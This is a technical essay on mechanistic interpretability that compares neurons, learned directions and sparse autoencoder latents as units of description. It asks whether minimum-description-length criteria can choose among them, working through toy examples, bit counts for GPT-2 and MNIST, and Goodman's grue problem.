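# Simplicity criteria for interpreting neural activations and the choice of unit of description

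## Background: activations, bases, features and description length

Mechanistic interpretability studies which properties of an input a trained neural network's internal activity carries, and which computations turn that activity into an output. As the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) observes, people design the training procedure but do not specify what the network learns from it. Researchers have to work that out afterwards, and usually more than one account fits the same activity. They tend to prefer the simplest account, which in practice means the one with the fewest parts, but they disagree about what the parts are. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), early work in the field often explained individual neurons, while newer work often explains learned sets of directions.

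The number of active parts in a layer's activations can depend on the basis used to describe them. Suppose a layer with two neurons produces the activations (3, 3), (1, 1), (2, −2) and (4, −4) on four inputs. Each activation has two active parts if we count neurons, but only one if we count along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1).

| Output of the layer | Active neurons | Amount of (1, 1) | Amount of (1, −1) | Active diagonals |
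|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, −2) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (4, −4) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Counting active parts, the description in diagonals is simpler than the one in neurons, with four parts instead of eight. But the neurons are already part of the network, whereas someone has to find the diagonals and state them before the count of four is meaningful.

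It is also unclear in what sense the second account is a discovery about the network. The four points could have fallen anywhere in the plane, so the fact that they fell on two lines is a real pattern in the layer's activity on these inputs. But the same four pairs of numbers could occur whether or not the rest of the network uses that pattern. If a unit in the next layer adds the two neurons together, it receives 6, 2, 0 and 0, so it responds to the first diagonal and not to the second. If it takes its input from the first neuron alone, it receives 3, 1, 2 and 4, which do not distinguish the two lines.

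### Activation vectors, neurons and bases

An activation vector is the list of numbers that one layer of a network produces for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word) when the input is text. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a small example. The previous layer outputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron multiplies these by its weights, 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and adds the results to get 0.666. It then applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its activation is 0.666. The layer's other two neurons have sums of 1.57 and about −3.02, so their activations are 1.57 and 0, and the layer's activation vector is roughly (0.67, 1.57, 0).

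ReLU is a nonlinear function, and it acts on each coordinate separately. A neuron, in the sense that matters here, is one coordinate of an activation vector at a place where a function of that kind acts. (A ReLU neuron could never produce the −2 in the two-neuron example. Many current language models use gated layers, which multiply the nonlinear function's output by a second number, and there negative activations are ordinary.)

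A basis is a set of directions that can be combined to build every activation vector in exactly one way, so each vector has one set of coordinates. The two neurons supply one basis of the plane, and the two diagonals supply another. Rewriting a vector's coordinates from one basis to another is called a change of basis. In the diagonal basis, the vector (x, y) has coordinates (x + y)/2 along (1, 1) and (x − y)/2 along (1, −1). The sum of these coordinates is x and their difference is y, so no information is lost. The coordinates also depend on the length chosen for each basis vector. For example, (1, 1) and (2, 2) have the same direction, but using (2, 2) as the basis vector halves the coordinate.

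In some parts of a network, a change of basis doesn't affect what the network does. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument for word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. If we apply any invertible linear map M to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that come next, the coordinate axes change completely but the model's outputs stay the same, so the original axes had no special status.

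This change of coordinates fails where a function such as ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU turns (2, −2) into (2, 0). In diagonal coordinates the same vector is (0, 2), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so converting back gives (2, −2). Because the result depends on the coordinates in which ReLU is applied, the architecture gives the neuron axes a special role there, and researchers call these axes a privileged basis.

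### Sites in a transformer

Nearly all the work on this question concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set out the relevant sites exactly. A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream:

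$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

Here $r^{(i)}$ is the residual stream after block $i$, $a^{(i)}$ is the attention output and $m^{(i)}$ is the MLP output. All three have the same width. Inside the MLP, the nonlinear function produces another vector, usually wider, called the MLP activations. The down-projection matrix then converts this vector into $m^{(i)}$, which is added to the residual stream.

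The MLP activations, before the down-projection, have neurons in the strict sense. The MLP outputs and the residual stream have coordinates, but no function acts on each coordinate separately, and Elhage and colleagues say the residual stream has no privileged basis. They typically reserve "neuron" for a privileged basis, but Arora and colleagues use "neuron basis" for the raw coordinates of all these sites. Comparing a count of neurons in one paper with a count of learned features in another therefore requires checking where in the block each count comes from.

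### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

"Feature" is a looser word. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions. The first, any function of the input, would admit arbitrary mixtures. The second, a property that humans understand, would exclude anything chemically important that a network trained on protein structures might represent but nobody has understood yet. They tentatively settled on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and granted that it is slightly circular. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found the word used for four different objects: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a small part of the network's computation that accounts for one behaviour). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points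 out that the word can also refer either to the thing inside the network that does the representing (the vehicle) or to the property it represents (the content).

In what follows a feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Most researchers also assume that each feature corresponds to a direction. If features 1 and 2 are present in amounts $x_1$ and $x_2$, and their directions are $W_1$ and $W_2$, then the activation vector is

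$$x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2$$

and so on for as many features as are present. The assumption is about how features combine inside the network. The features themselves may depend on the input in very complicated ways.

Algebra alone doesn't determine which directions are features and which are mixtures. Elhage and colleagues write that cat and car seem to be features, while cat + car and cat − car seem to be mixtures, and most people would agree. But in the two-neuron layer, the diagonals are the sum and difference of the neuron axes, and the neuron axes are (up to a factor of two) the sum and difference of the diagonals, so each pair is a mixture of the other. If one pair is more basic, the reason must come from something else, such as the data, the rest of the network, or what an investigator can do with that pair.

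A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Suppose the first diagonal marks French text and the second marks a closing bracket. Then each neuron is active for both, and a researcher who looked through the inputs that activate one neuron most strongly would find a mix of French text and closing brackets. This happens because the features lie at an angle to the neurons, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

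Superposition is the stronger hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. At sites without neurons, the comparison is with the number of dimensions. If the two-neuron layer stored a third feature, the three directions could not all be at right angles, because they would lie in the same plane. If superposition is common, no basis of the layer can give every feature its own coordinate, because a basis has only as many directions as the space has dimensions.

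### Sparse autoencoders

The usual response to superposition is to learn a dictionary, which is a set of directions, normally more numerous than the neurons, whose weighted sums reproduce the activation vectors. The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of the large one. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for Google's open collection of SAEs, write it as an encoder followed by a decoder:

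$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and returns a longer list $f(x)$, most of whose entries are zero. The function σ keeps the entries from going negative. In the version McDougall and colleagues mostly use, σ also sets an entry to zero if it is below a threshold, and each entry has its own learned threshold. The decoder multiplies each entry of $f(x)$ by the corresponding column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, then adds the results and a constant term $b_{\text{dec}}$ to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, and the number of columns is the dictionary size.

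A latent is one dictionary entry together with its activation, and it is a candidate feature. McDougall and colleagues use the word to distinguish what an SAE has learned from the features that the language model is supposed to contain.

Training minimises a sum of two penalties:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the number of latents that are not zero on this input, known as L0, multiplied by a coefficient λ. A larger λ gives fewer active latents but a worse reconstruction (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*). Earlier SAEs penalised the sum of the latents' activations (L1) instead of their number. L1 is easier to train with, because a count does not change when an activation moves slightly, so it has no useful slope and training must rely on an estimate.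 The SAEs in Google's collection have between about 16,000 and a million dictionary entries, with L0 targets from 10 to 150. Describing one token therefore takes some tens of latents, a small fraction of the dictionary.

The two-neuron example can be written in this form by hand. The dictionary is (1, 1) and (1, −1), the constants are zero, and the encoder computes (x + y)/2 and (x − y)/2 and sets negative results to zero. This reconstructs all four vectors exactly with an L0 of 1, so the objective is λ for each vector. A dictionary of neuron axes would need a third entry, (0, −1), because latents cannot be negative, and the objective would be 2λ for each vector, so minimizing it favors the diagonal dictionary.

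Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, uses rotation to explain why sparsity favours one set of axes. If two coordinates are usually active together, one can rotate the pair freely and reconstruct the data just as well, so there is no reason to name either coordinate. If the data tend to use one coordinate at a time, most rotations destroy that sparsity. In the example, any pair of axes other than the diagonals gives at least two of the four vectors two active parts.

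Sparsity still does not make the answer unique. Zhao warns against reading an SAE as revealing "the" feature basis, partly because no amount of reconstruction can separate two features that always occur together. Joshi and colleagues likewise hold that a sparse basis with low reconstruction error does not establish uniqueness. (Strictly speaking an SAE's dictionary is not a basis when it has more entries than the space has dimensions, since the same vector then has many decompositions. The literature often calls it one anyway.)

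Even in the toy case, a dictionary made of the four vectors themselves also gives perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1. The SAE objective therefore scores it the same as the diagonals, although it merely memorises the data. This happens because L0 counts only the entries used to reconstruct each vector, so adding entries to the dictionary doesn't increase it.

### Description length and the two-part code

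Description length is the number of bits needed to send a description under a stated code. Any regularity in the data can be used to shorten the description. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a 10,000-bit sequence that repeats 0001. Sending it literally takes 10,000 bits, but a one-line program that prints 2,500 copies of 0001 is far shorter. The results of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly can't be compressed like this.

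The minimum description length principle (MDL) turns this into a rule for choosing among hypotheses. In its simplest form, the two-part code, it prefers the hypothesis H that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis, and L(D | H) is the number that describe the data D once the hypothesis is in hand. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, present it as a message from Alice to Bob: Alice first sends the model, then sends whatever Bob still needs to recover the data. Grünwald's standard illustration is fitting a curve to points. A straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large errors to list. A polynomial that passes through every point leaves no errors, but its coefficients cost a great deal. The shortest total usually lies in between.

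The two accounts of the two-neuron layer compare as follows.

- Code: each number costs 8 bits, choosing a diagonal costs 1 bit, and Bob already knows the neuron axes.
- Neurons, model: 0 bits.
- Neurons, data: 4 vectors × 2 numbers × 8 bits = 64 bits.
- Diagonals, model: 2 directions × 2 numbers × 8 bits = 32 bits.
- Diagonals, data: 4 vectors × (1 + 8) bits = 36 bits, which makes 68 in all.

Describing the four vectors takes 64 bits with the neurons and 68 with the diagonals. Adding a fifth vector on either diagonal makes the diagonal description shorter, at 77 bits against 80, and for a thousand vectors the diagonals need 9,032 bits and the neurons 16,000. The dictionary that memorises the four vectors takes 64 bits to send and 2 bits per vector to use, or 72 bits in total. Total description length therefore distinguishes this dictionary from the diagonals, which L0 could not do.

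Using one bit to choose a diagonal assumed that both are equally common. In general, the best code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits for an event of probability $p$, so more frequent events get shorter codes. If nine in ten vectors lay on the first diagonal, specifying it would take about 0.15 bits and specifying the other about 3.3, for an average of just under half a bit. Real codes reach such fractions by encoding many choices together. This link between probabilities and code lengths lets MDL assign a description length to almost any statistical hypothesis.

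Choosing the code is harder. Grünwald writes that descriptions are always relative to some method of description, and that the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, so the two-part procedure is in danger of becoming arbitrary. In the example, the neurons needed fewer bits for four vectors only because we assumed that Bob knew their axes in advance. If he had also known the diagonals, they would have needed 36 bits and the neurons 64. Such assumptions about the model matter less with more data, but the result still depends on assumptions about how to send the data. Alice could use the neurons, without any reference to diagonals, and send the first activation in 8 bits, plus 1 bit for whether the second is equal or opposite to it. After a few bits to state the rule, this also takes 9 bits per vector.

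For fully general programming languages, the invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. The shortest programs for the same data in two such languages differ in length by at most a constant, however long the data. But the theorem is of little use for small samples, and no program can find the shortest description of every data set. Practical MDL therefore uses restricted codes, and Grünwald recommends choosing them by drawing on what is already known about the problem.

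### Positions on the unit of description

- Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a two-part message about activations and prefer the dictionary whose message is shortest, so that description length chooses the units.
- On the opposite view, a simplicity principle can rank accounts only after someone has fixed what the accounts may contain, so the units come first.
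- Arora and colleagues defend the neurons of the MLP, which in their experiments describe a model's behaviour about as sparsely as SAE latents do.
- Advocates of learned features hold that the properties a network represents lie along directions that cut across the neurons, and that a dictionary is the way to recover them.
- Others describe the weights in place of the activations, dividing them into parameter components that sum to the whole network and of which any one input needs only a few.

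## The case that description length can choose the units

In the two-neuron example, L0 gave the same score to the two diagonals and to a dictionary that memorised all four vectors, but their description lengths, measured in total bits, differed. In 2024 Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed using description length to choose among real SAEs. This choice arises in practice because SAEs trained with different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels produce different lists of latents. If description length can rank those lists, simplicity can be a criterion for choosing the units as well as the account written in them.

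### Sender and receiver

Applied to an SAE, the two-part code has a sender transmit the decoder once and then, for each activation vector, the latent activations z. A friend uses the two to rebuild the vectors approximately, and the description length of the SAE is the cost of both parts:

$$DL(\text{SAE}) = |z|_{\text{bits}} + |Dec|_{\text{bits}}$$

The encoder doesn't count toward the description length, because the receiver doesn't need it to reconstruct the activations. The latents take more bits as the number of vectors grows, but a fixed dictionary does not, so with enough data the latents account for nearly all the bits.

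An SAE rarely rebuilds a vector exactly, and without some limit on the error the cheapest SAE would be one that sends nothing. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore fix a tolerance ε and define

$$MDL_\varepsilon(x) = \min DL(\text{SAE}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Loss(x, \hat{x}) < \varepsilon$$

An SAE that reaches this minimum is ε-MDL-optimal. In Grünwald's curve-fitting example, the leftover errors add to the description length, but here any error below ε adds nothing, so the result depends a good deal on ε. The loss can be the squared reconstruction error or the rise in the language model's prediction error when the reconstructions replace the original activations. In the second case, how much reconstruction error is tolerated depends on how the rest of the network uses the reconstructions.

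### Independent additivity

A compressed file is shorter than the text it encodes and much harder to read, so a short message is not automatically a good explanation. Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement that they call independent additivity. The explanation of several latents together should be the sum of the explanations of each one:

$$e(z) \approx \sum_i e(z_i)$$

For vectors the sum is ordinary addition, and for verbal explanations it is more like stringing adjectives together. A latent's meaning must not depend on which others are active, because there would be too many combinations for anyone to learn. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs and far more groups of three or more. The same problem arises in interventions, where a researcher who increases one latent wants to predict the effect without checking all the others.

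A linear decoder meets the requirement automatically, because it adds one vector for each active latent. A decoder that arranges latents in trees, where a child can be active only if its parent is, also meets it. An arbitrary nonlinear decoder does not, although it might compress the activations further. The requirement is based on what human readers can manage, and it rules out some shorter codes. The proposal therefore looks for the shortest description only among codes that meet the requirement.

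The same condition settles how to count. If each latent has its own explanation, the sender encodes each latent separately, and the total is the sum of their entropies. The entropy of a latent is the average number of bits per value under the best code for that latent alone:

$$H(p_i) = \sum_z -p_i(z)\log_2 p_i(z)$$

### Bits per token in GPT-2

There is a simpler upper bound for a sender who does not know how often each latent is active. The sender has to name each active latent and give its value. Naming one of D dictionary entries takes log₂ D bits, and the value takes B bits, so

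$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this to an openly available SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, a small language model. It has 25,000 entries and an L0 of 65. They allow 7 bits per value (8-bit numbers without the sign, since latents are never negative). As log₂ 25,000 is about 14.6, the cost is 65 × 21.6, or 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw coordinates at 7 bits each takes 5,376. (These are coordinates of the residual stream, so they are not neurons in the strict sense.)

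Their other comparison is a dictionary so large that every activation vector has its own entry, which brings L0 down to 1. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE's training sequences were 128 tokens long, so they set D to 50,257¹²⁸. Identifying one entry then takes 128 × 15.6, or about 1,999 bits. They report 13,993, which is 7 times 1,999. But their formula adds the 7 bits for the value instead of multiplying by them, so the result should be 2,006.

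| Description | Active entries | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry per possible sequence | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 (printed as 13,993) |
| Raw coordinates | 768 | none | 5,376 |

The SAE still has the shortest description after the correction, but its advantage over the one-entry dictionary falls from a factor of ten to about 1.4. The one-entry dictionary now has a shorter description than the raw coordinates, whereas in the printed figures it had the longest of the three.

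The figure of 2,006 bits overstates what memorising requires, because the dictionary needs entries only for vectors that occur in the data. With a billion tokens, naming one of a billion entries takes 30 bits, so the memorising dictionary would need 37 bits per token and would easily beat the SAE. The formula doesn't penalise this dictionary because it leaves out the decoder. Each entry consists of 768 numbers, or 6,144 bits at 8 bits each, and serves a single token, so including the decoder brings the total to about 6,181 bits per token. A dictionary with one entry per vector grows with the data, so the usual reason for ignoring the decoder, that its size stays fixed, doesn't apply.

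It is reasonable to leave the SAE's dictionary out of the description length. The dictionary has 25,000 × 768 numbers, which take about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token compared with the raw coordinates, so the total savings exceed the size of the dictionary after roughly 39,000 tokens, or some 300 training sequences.

Ayonrinde and colleagues grant that the comparison is slightly unfair, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance and the alternatives are exact. They do not correct for this, but even a rough correction makes a large difference. If the receiver accepts an error of 7% of the variance, the raw coordinates don't need 7 bits each either. For numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, an ideal code needs ½ log₂(1/0.07), or about 1.9 bits each, which makes about 1,470 bits for all 768. The SAE's figure is also too high, because the formula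 includes bits for the order of the 65 active latents, which the receiver doesn't need. Removing them saves log₂(65!), about 302 bits, and leaves about 1,100. With both corrections, the SAE's description is a quarter shorter than the raw one at equal error, instead of almost three quarters shorter as in the original comparison, and it takes about 400,000 tokens for the bits saved to equal the bits needed to send the dictionary.

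### Feature splitting

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent, which is called feature splitting. The narrower latents sometimes mark a useful distinction, but splitting can also produce dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts. Minimizing L0 does not prevent this useless kind of splitting, as a toy example shows.

Two properties, A and B, are each either present or absent, and their directions are $v_A$ and $v_B$. One dictionary has a latent for each property. Another has three latents that are never active together: one for A without B, one for B without A, and one for both, with the direction $v_A + v_B$. Both dictionaries reconstruct every vector exactly. If A and B each occur on 10% of inputs, each latent in the first dictionary has an entropy of 0.469 bits, so that dictionary needs 0.938 bits per input. The number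 of bits the second dictionary needs depends on how often A and B occur together.

| A and B occur together on | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

The split lowers L0 in both rows, but it lowers the number of bits only in the second, where "both" is common enough to justify its own short code. The split starts to save bits when the two properties coincide on about 2.5% of inputs, which is two and a half times the rate expected by chance.

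The two dictionaries carry exactly the same information, since either one lets the friend work out which of four cases holds (neither, A only, B only, both). A code written for the four cases jointly would use 0.938 bits in the first row and 0.680 in the second with either dictionary. The dictionaries differ in the table only because independent additivity requires the sender to encode each latent separately. Under that rule, the dictionary that needs the fewest bits is the one whose latents are closest to statistically independent. So in this example, description length chooses the units only when combined with a requirement about what units should be like.

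Description length and L0 also favour different codes when features form a hierarchy. An ordinary SAE would tend to learn one latent for birds and another for other animals. A hierarchical code would instead send whether there is an animal and, only if there is, whether it is a bird. If half the inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird, the separate latents take 1.62 bits and the hierarchical code takes 1.5. But L0 is lower for the separate latents, at 0.5 against 0.75, so training for low L0 would never favour the hierarchy. Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that SAEs should have structures that match the hierarchies in their data.

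### Handwritten digits

The paper's one experiment uses MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on the images themselves rather than on a network's activations, so a reader can at least see whether the latents look like sensible parts. They set a tolerance of 0.0150 mean squared error and trained SAEs with various dictionary sizes and L0 values to reach it. Then they rounded the latent activations as coarsely as they could without noticeably raising the error. About 5 bits per nonzero value was enough. They added up the entropies for each SAE and picked the one with the smallest sum.

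With narrow dictionaries and many active latents, most of the bits encoded the latents' values, and the latents looked like small fragments of digits or, at the dense extreme, diffuse patterns over the whole image. With wide dictionaries and few active latents, most of the bits specified which latents were active, and the latents looked like whole digits from the dataset. The description length was lowest between these extremes, where the latents were pen strokes, long enough to recognise but general enough to appear in several digits.

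Minimising the bit count produced strokes, which most people would have named as the parts of a digit, without anyone specifying them in advance. That is real evidence for the criterion, though it comes from one dataset and from looking at a random sample of latents. The procedure again adds up only the entropies and leaves out the bits needed to describe the dictionary, which matter more here than with a language model. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so a dictionary of 1,000 entries at 8 bits per number would add about 105 bits per image. Counting those bits would push the minimum towards narrower dictionaries, but it is unclear by how much.

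The method selects from already trained SAEs. Ayonrinde and colleagues list this as a limitation because training a set of SAEs for a large model is expensive. They suggest including the entropy directly in the training objective.

### Two codes for one vector

So far the question has been which dictionary to use. But even a settled dictionary usually allows many descriptions of the same vector, and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) draws the consequence that reading off "the" latents takes an additional principle for selecting one of them. Sparsity is the usual principle, and it can end in a tie. Suppose the dictionary contains $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3 = f_2 - a f_1$. Then

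$$f_1 + f_2 = (1+a)\,f_1 + f_3$$

Both sides have two active latents and give the same vector, so they have equal L0 and equal error. If $f_2$ and $f_3$ have different labels, the activation has two different explanations. The encoder outputs one set of latents, but another encoder for the same dictionary could output the other.

Something like this happens in Gemma Scope, Google's earlier collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. In a layer 16 SAE with about 16,000 entries, entries 2861, 12998 and 16146 are related in roughly this way, with a = 0.01. Going by the automatically generated labels, the code that uses the first two is entirely about symbols, while the code that uses the first and third is about expressing inability.

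Bits can break the tie because they depend on how usual each value is. With a = 3, the competing values of $f_1$ are 1 and 4. If $f_1$ is near 1 in a quarter of the cases where it is active, and near 4 in one case out of 64, these values cost 2 bits and 6 bits. The first code is then 4 bits shorter, provided that $f_2$ and $f_3$ cost the same. (The sum of the activations, L1, would break the tie too, at 2 against 5. But that adds a third criterion to sparsity and error, and it isn't obvious why it should be L1 and not some other norm.)

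The Gemma case is harder than the invented one because coarse rounding would merge the competing values of $f_1$, 1 and 1.01, and $f_2$ and $f_3$ point in almost the same direction. Description length would then favor whichever of $f_2$ and $f_3$ is active more often in the data, since frequent latents take fewer bits to name. It's hard to see why that frequency should be evidence about which label is right for this particular activation.

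Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) say in *Evaluating Explanations* that switching from sparsity to description length solves the problems of unwanted feature splitting, choosing a dictionary size, and non-unique explanations in SAEs. That claim seems too strong to me, since the evidence consists of toy examples, one experiment with digits and some estimates for GPT-2.

### Why a simpler explanation should be a better one

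Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue for simplicity more generally. They start from a case in which two teams analysed the same algorithmic task and gave contradictory explanations of the same model, both of which looked valid. To help researchers choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose the Explanatory Virtues Framework, which draws on four accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science. They define a virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth. They rank simplicity among the three most important virtues for choosing between explanations, alongside fruitfulness (success with data that were not available when someone devised the explanation) and being hard to vary.

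An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it improves the balance between fit and complexity. Formally, it is a local maximum of

$$\log(Acc(E)) - k(E)$$

where Acc(E) is the probability of the data given the explanation and k(E) is some measure of complexity. If k is a length in bits and the logarithm is to base 2, this is the two-part code with its sign reversed: k(E) is L(H), and −log₂ Acc(E) is L(D | H). An explanation with the shortest total description is therefore also hard to vary.

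The framework has three measures of simplicity:

- Parsimony is the number of entities in the explanation.
- Conciseness is its description length in bits, given a background theory.
- Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it.

The proposal for SAEs replaces sparsity, which is a form of parsimony, with conciseness. In the feature-splitting example, parsimony applied to the latents active on each input always favours the split, while conciseness favours it only when A and B occur together often enough. Kolmogorov complexity is nearly the same for the two dictionaries, because a few lines of code can translate one set of latents into the other.

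Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that it is not always clear what counts as an entity when measuring parsimony, and that parsimony counts a simple entity as much as an intricate one. Conciseness gives intricate entities more weight, but how much more depends on the background theory, and so on the language of the description. They say the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is still an open question. They also doubt that description length is enough to pick out latents that matter to the network, because some latents help with reconstruction but have little effect on the model's output.

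The compact proofs method turns an explanation of a model into a formal proof of a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A good explanation gives a bound close to the actual accuracy and takes little computation to check. The method could be used to compare explanations written in different units, since every proof is about the same model's accuracy. As of 2025, however, nobody knew how to get informative bounds for models much larger than those already studied this way.

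### What later work has counted

Later papers also treat SAEs as compression but differ in what they count. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses L1 to measure description length. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, use L0 and assume that sender and receiver share the decoder in advance, so the dictionary doesn't count toward the description length. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) applies description length to the weights instead of the activations.

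*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Pearce and Sharkey from the original proposal, has the fullest count of description length and uses it to choose how many dimensions a unit should have. Its dictionaries consist of blocks, each a small group of directions that are active or inactive together. A block size of 1 gives an SAE whose units are single directions. Reconstruction keeps improving as blocks grow, so it can't determine the block size. The paper instead adds up the bits needed to describe which blocks are active, the coordinates within those blocks, the remaining error, and the dictionary, with the dictionary's bits spread over all the tokens.

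Grouping directions into blocks saves bits mainly in identifying which directions are active. With 24,576 separate directions, identifying the 24 active ones takes about 271 bits. If the same directions are grouped into 8,192 blocks of three, identifying 8 active blocks takes about 89 bits. But larger blocks require sending more coordinates, some of which may be of little use on a given input.

Fel and colleagues tested this on DINOv3, a vision model. They set the tolerance by degrading its activations until performance on other tasks suffered. Image classification and segmentation held up until about 20% of the variance was removed, but depth estimation held up only until about 10%. At the 20% level, the version with perpendicular directions inside each block gave its shortest descriptions at block sizes from 2 to 4, and these were shorter than the descriptions from single directions at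 every dictionary width and sparsity they tried. A version with fewer constraints gave its shortest descriptions at sizes from 1 to 3. The minima were shallow, and Fel and colleagues regard only the direction of the effect as reliable. A separate measurement also supports blocks of a few dimensions. When they allowed blocks of 16 dimensions, the average block made substantial use of only about three.

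This goes further than choosing a dictionary size, because description length now bears on what kind of thing a unit is. But the candidates all came from one family, flat blocks of equal size whose contributions add up.

Mencattini and colleagues question whether short codes are the readable ones. They assume a known set of true concepts with orthogonal directions, and call a latent polysemantic to the extent that it mixes concepts. Suppose A and B from the splitting example have directions of length 1, and the dictionary has room for only one entry to cover both. An entry for B alone misses A on 10% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.10. An entry for $v_A + v_B$ is exact when both occur and off by 1 when only one does. If A and B are independent, its error is 0.18 and the pure entry is better. If they coincide on 8% of inputs, its error is 0.04 and the mixed entry is better. More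 generally, they prove that requiring latents to be purer can never improve the best achievable combination of L0 and error, and makes it worse whenever the best SAE is polysemantic.

The proof of that second part relies on strong simplifying assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible and also appears in the original proposal. At 8% coincidence, the bit count also favoured a latent for "both". Whether such a latent wrongly merges two concepts or represents a concept in its own right depends on the list of true concepts, which we don't have for real networks.

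Mencattini and colleagues' evidence from real models is ambiguous. Their theory predicts that one SAE should be more polysemantic than another if it has fewer active latents without more error, or less error without more active latents. They checked this on SAEs for Google's Gemma models, using a common score in which a language model judges how interpretable the latents are. For one type of SAE, the score contradicted the prediction in 89% of such pairs. They conclude that the score is probably unreliable, but the result would also be expected if shorter and more accurate descriptions are easier to interpret, as Ayonrinde and colleagues hold.

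Other recent work tries to make the bit count more rigorous. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) builds a formal theory in which measures of faithfulness and complexity stand in for description length, and gives a condition under which reducing complexity is guaranteed to improve the explanation. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, want to measure the complexity of the features themselves as well as of the activations they produce. They call description length the natural candidate but say it needs a class of models whose own length is well defined before any data are observed. They choose quadratic functions, which a list of coefficients specifies completely.

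## The case that units must be fixed before simplicity can rank

Every bit count in the previous section depended on earlier choices, such as which axes Bob already knew. People who hold that the units come first think these choices determine which description counts as simpler. They argue that "simpler" means "shorter in some vocabulary", so a researcher who has not yet chosen between neurons and diagonals has no vocabulary in which to compare them. The argument predates work on neural networks, and its standard example is about emeralds.

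### Grue

Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either examined before some future time t and green, or not examined before t and blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses imply different colors for the first emerald examined after t.

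Whether grue is more complicated than green depends on which words we start with. If we start with green and blue, the definition of grue needs a date. But suppose someone grew up with grue and "bleen", which applies to things that are examined before t and blue, or not examined before t and green. They would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", so for them green needs the date and grue is the simple word. Each pair of words can be defined from the other in the same way, so according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, no test of grammar or meaning can pick out the words that are fit for generalising.

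The neurons and diagonals of the two-neuron layer have the same symmetry, since each direction in one pair is a mixture of the two directions in the other. Whichever pair a researcher starts from, the other pair looks compound.

Scorzato (2025) puts the problem more generally in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*. Any theory, however complicated, can be written as the single hypothesis "Ξ = 0" if the symbol Ξ is defined to stand for everything the theory asserts, arranged so that the theory holds when Ξ is zero. Counting hypotheses therefore cannot rank theories.

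Goodman's own solution was entrenchment, the rule that we should generalise with the words people have successfully used to generalise in the past. In interpretability, this would favour whichever unit researchers had used longest, but long use is a poor reason to think a network uses that unit.

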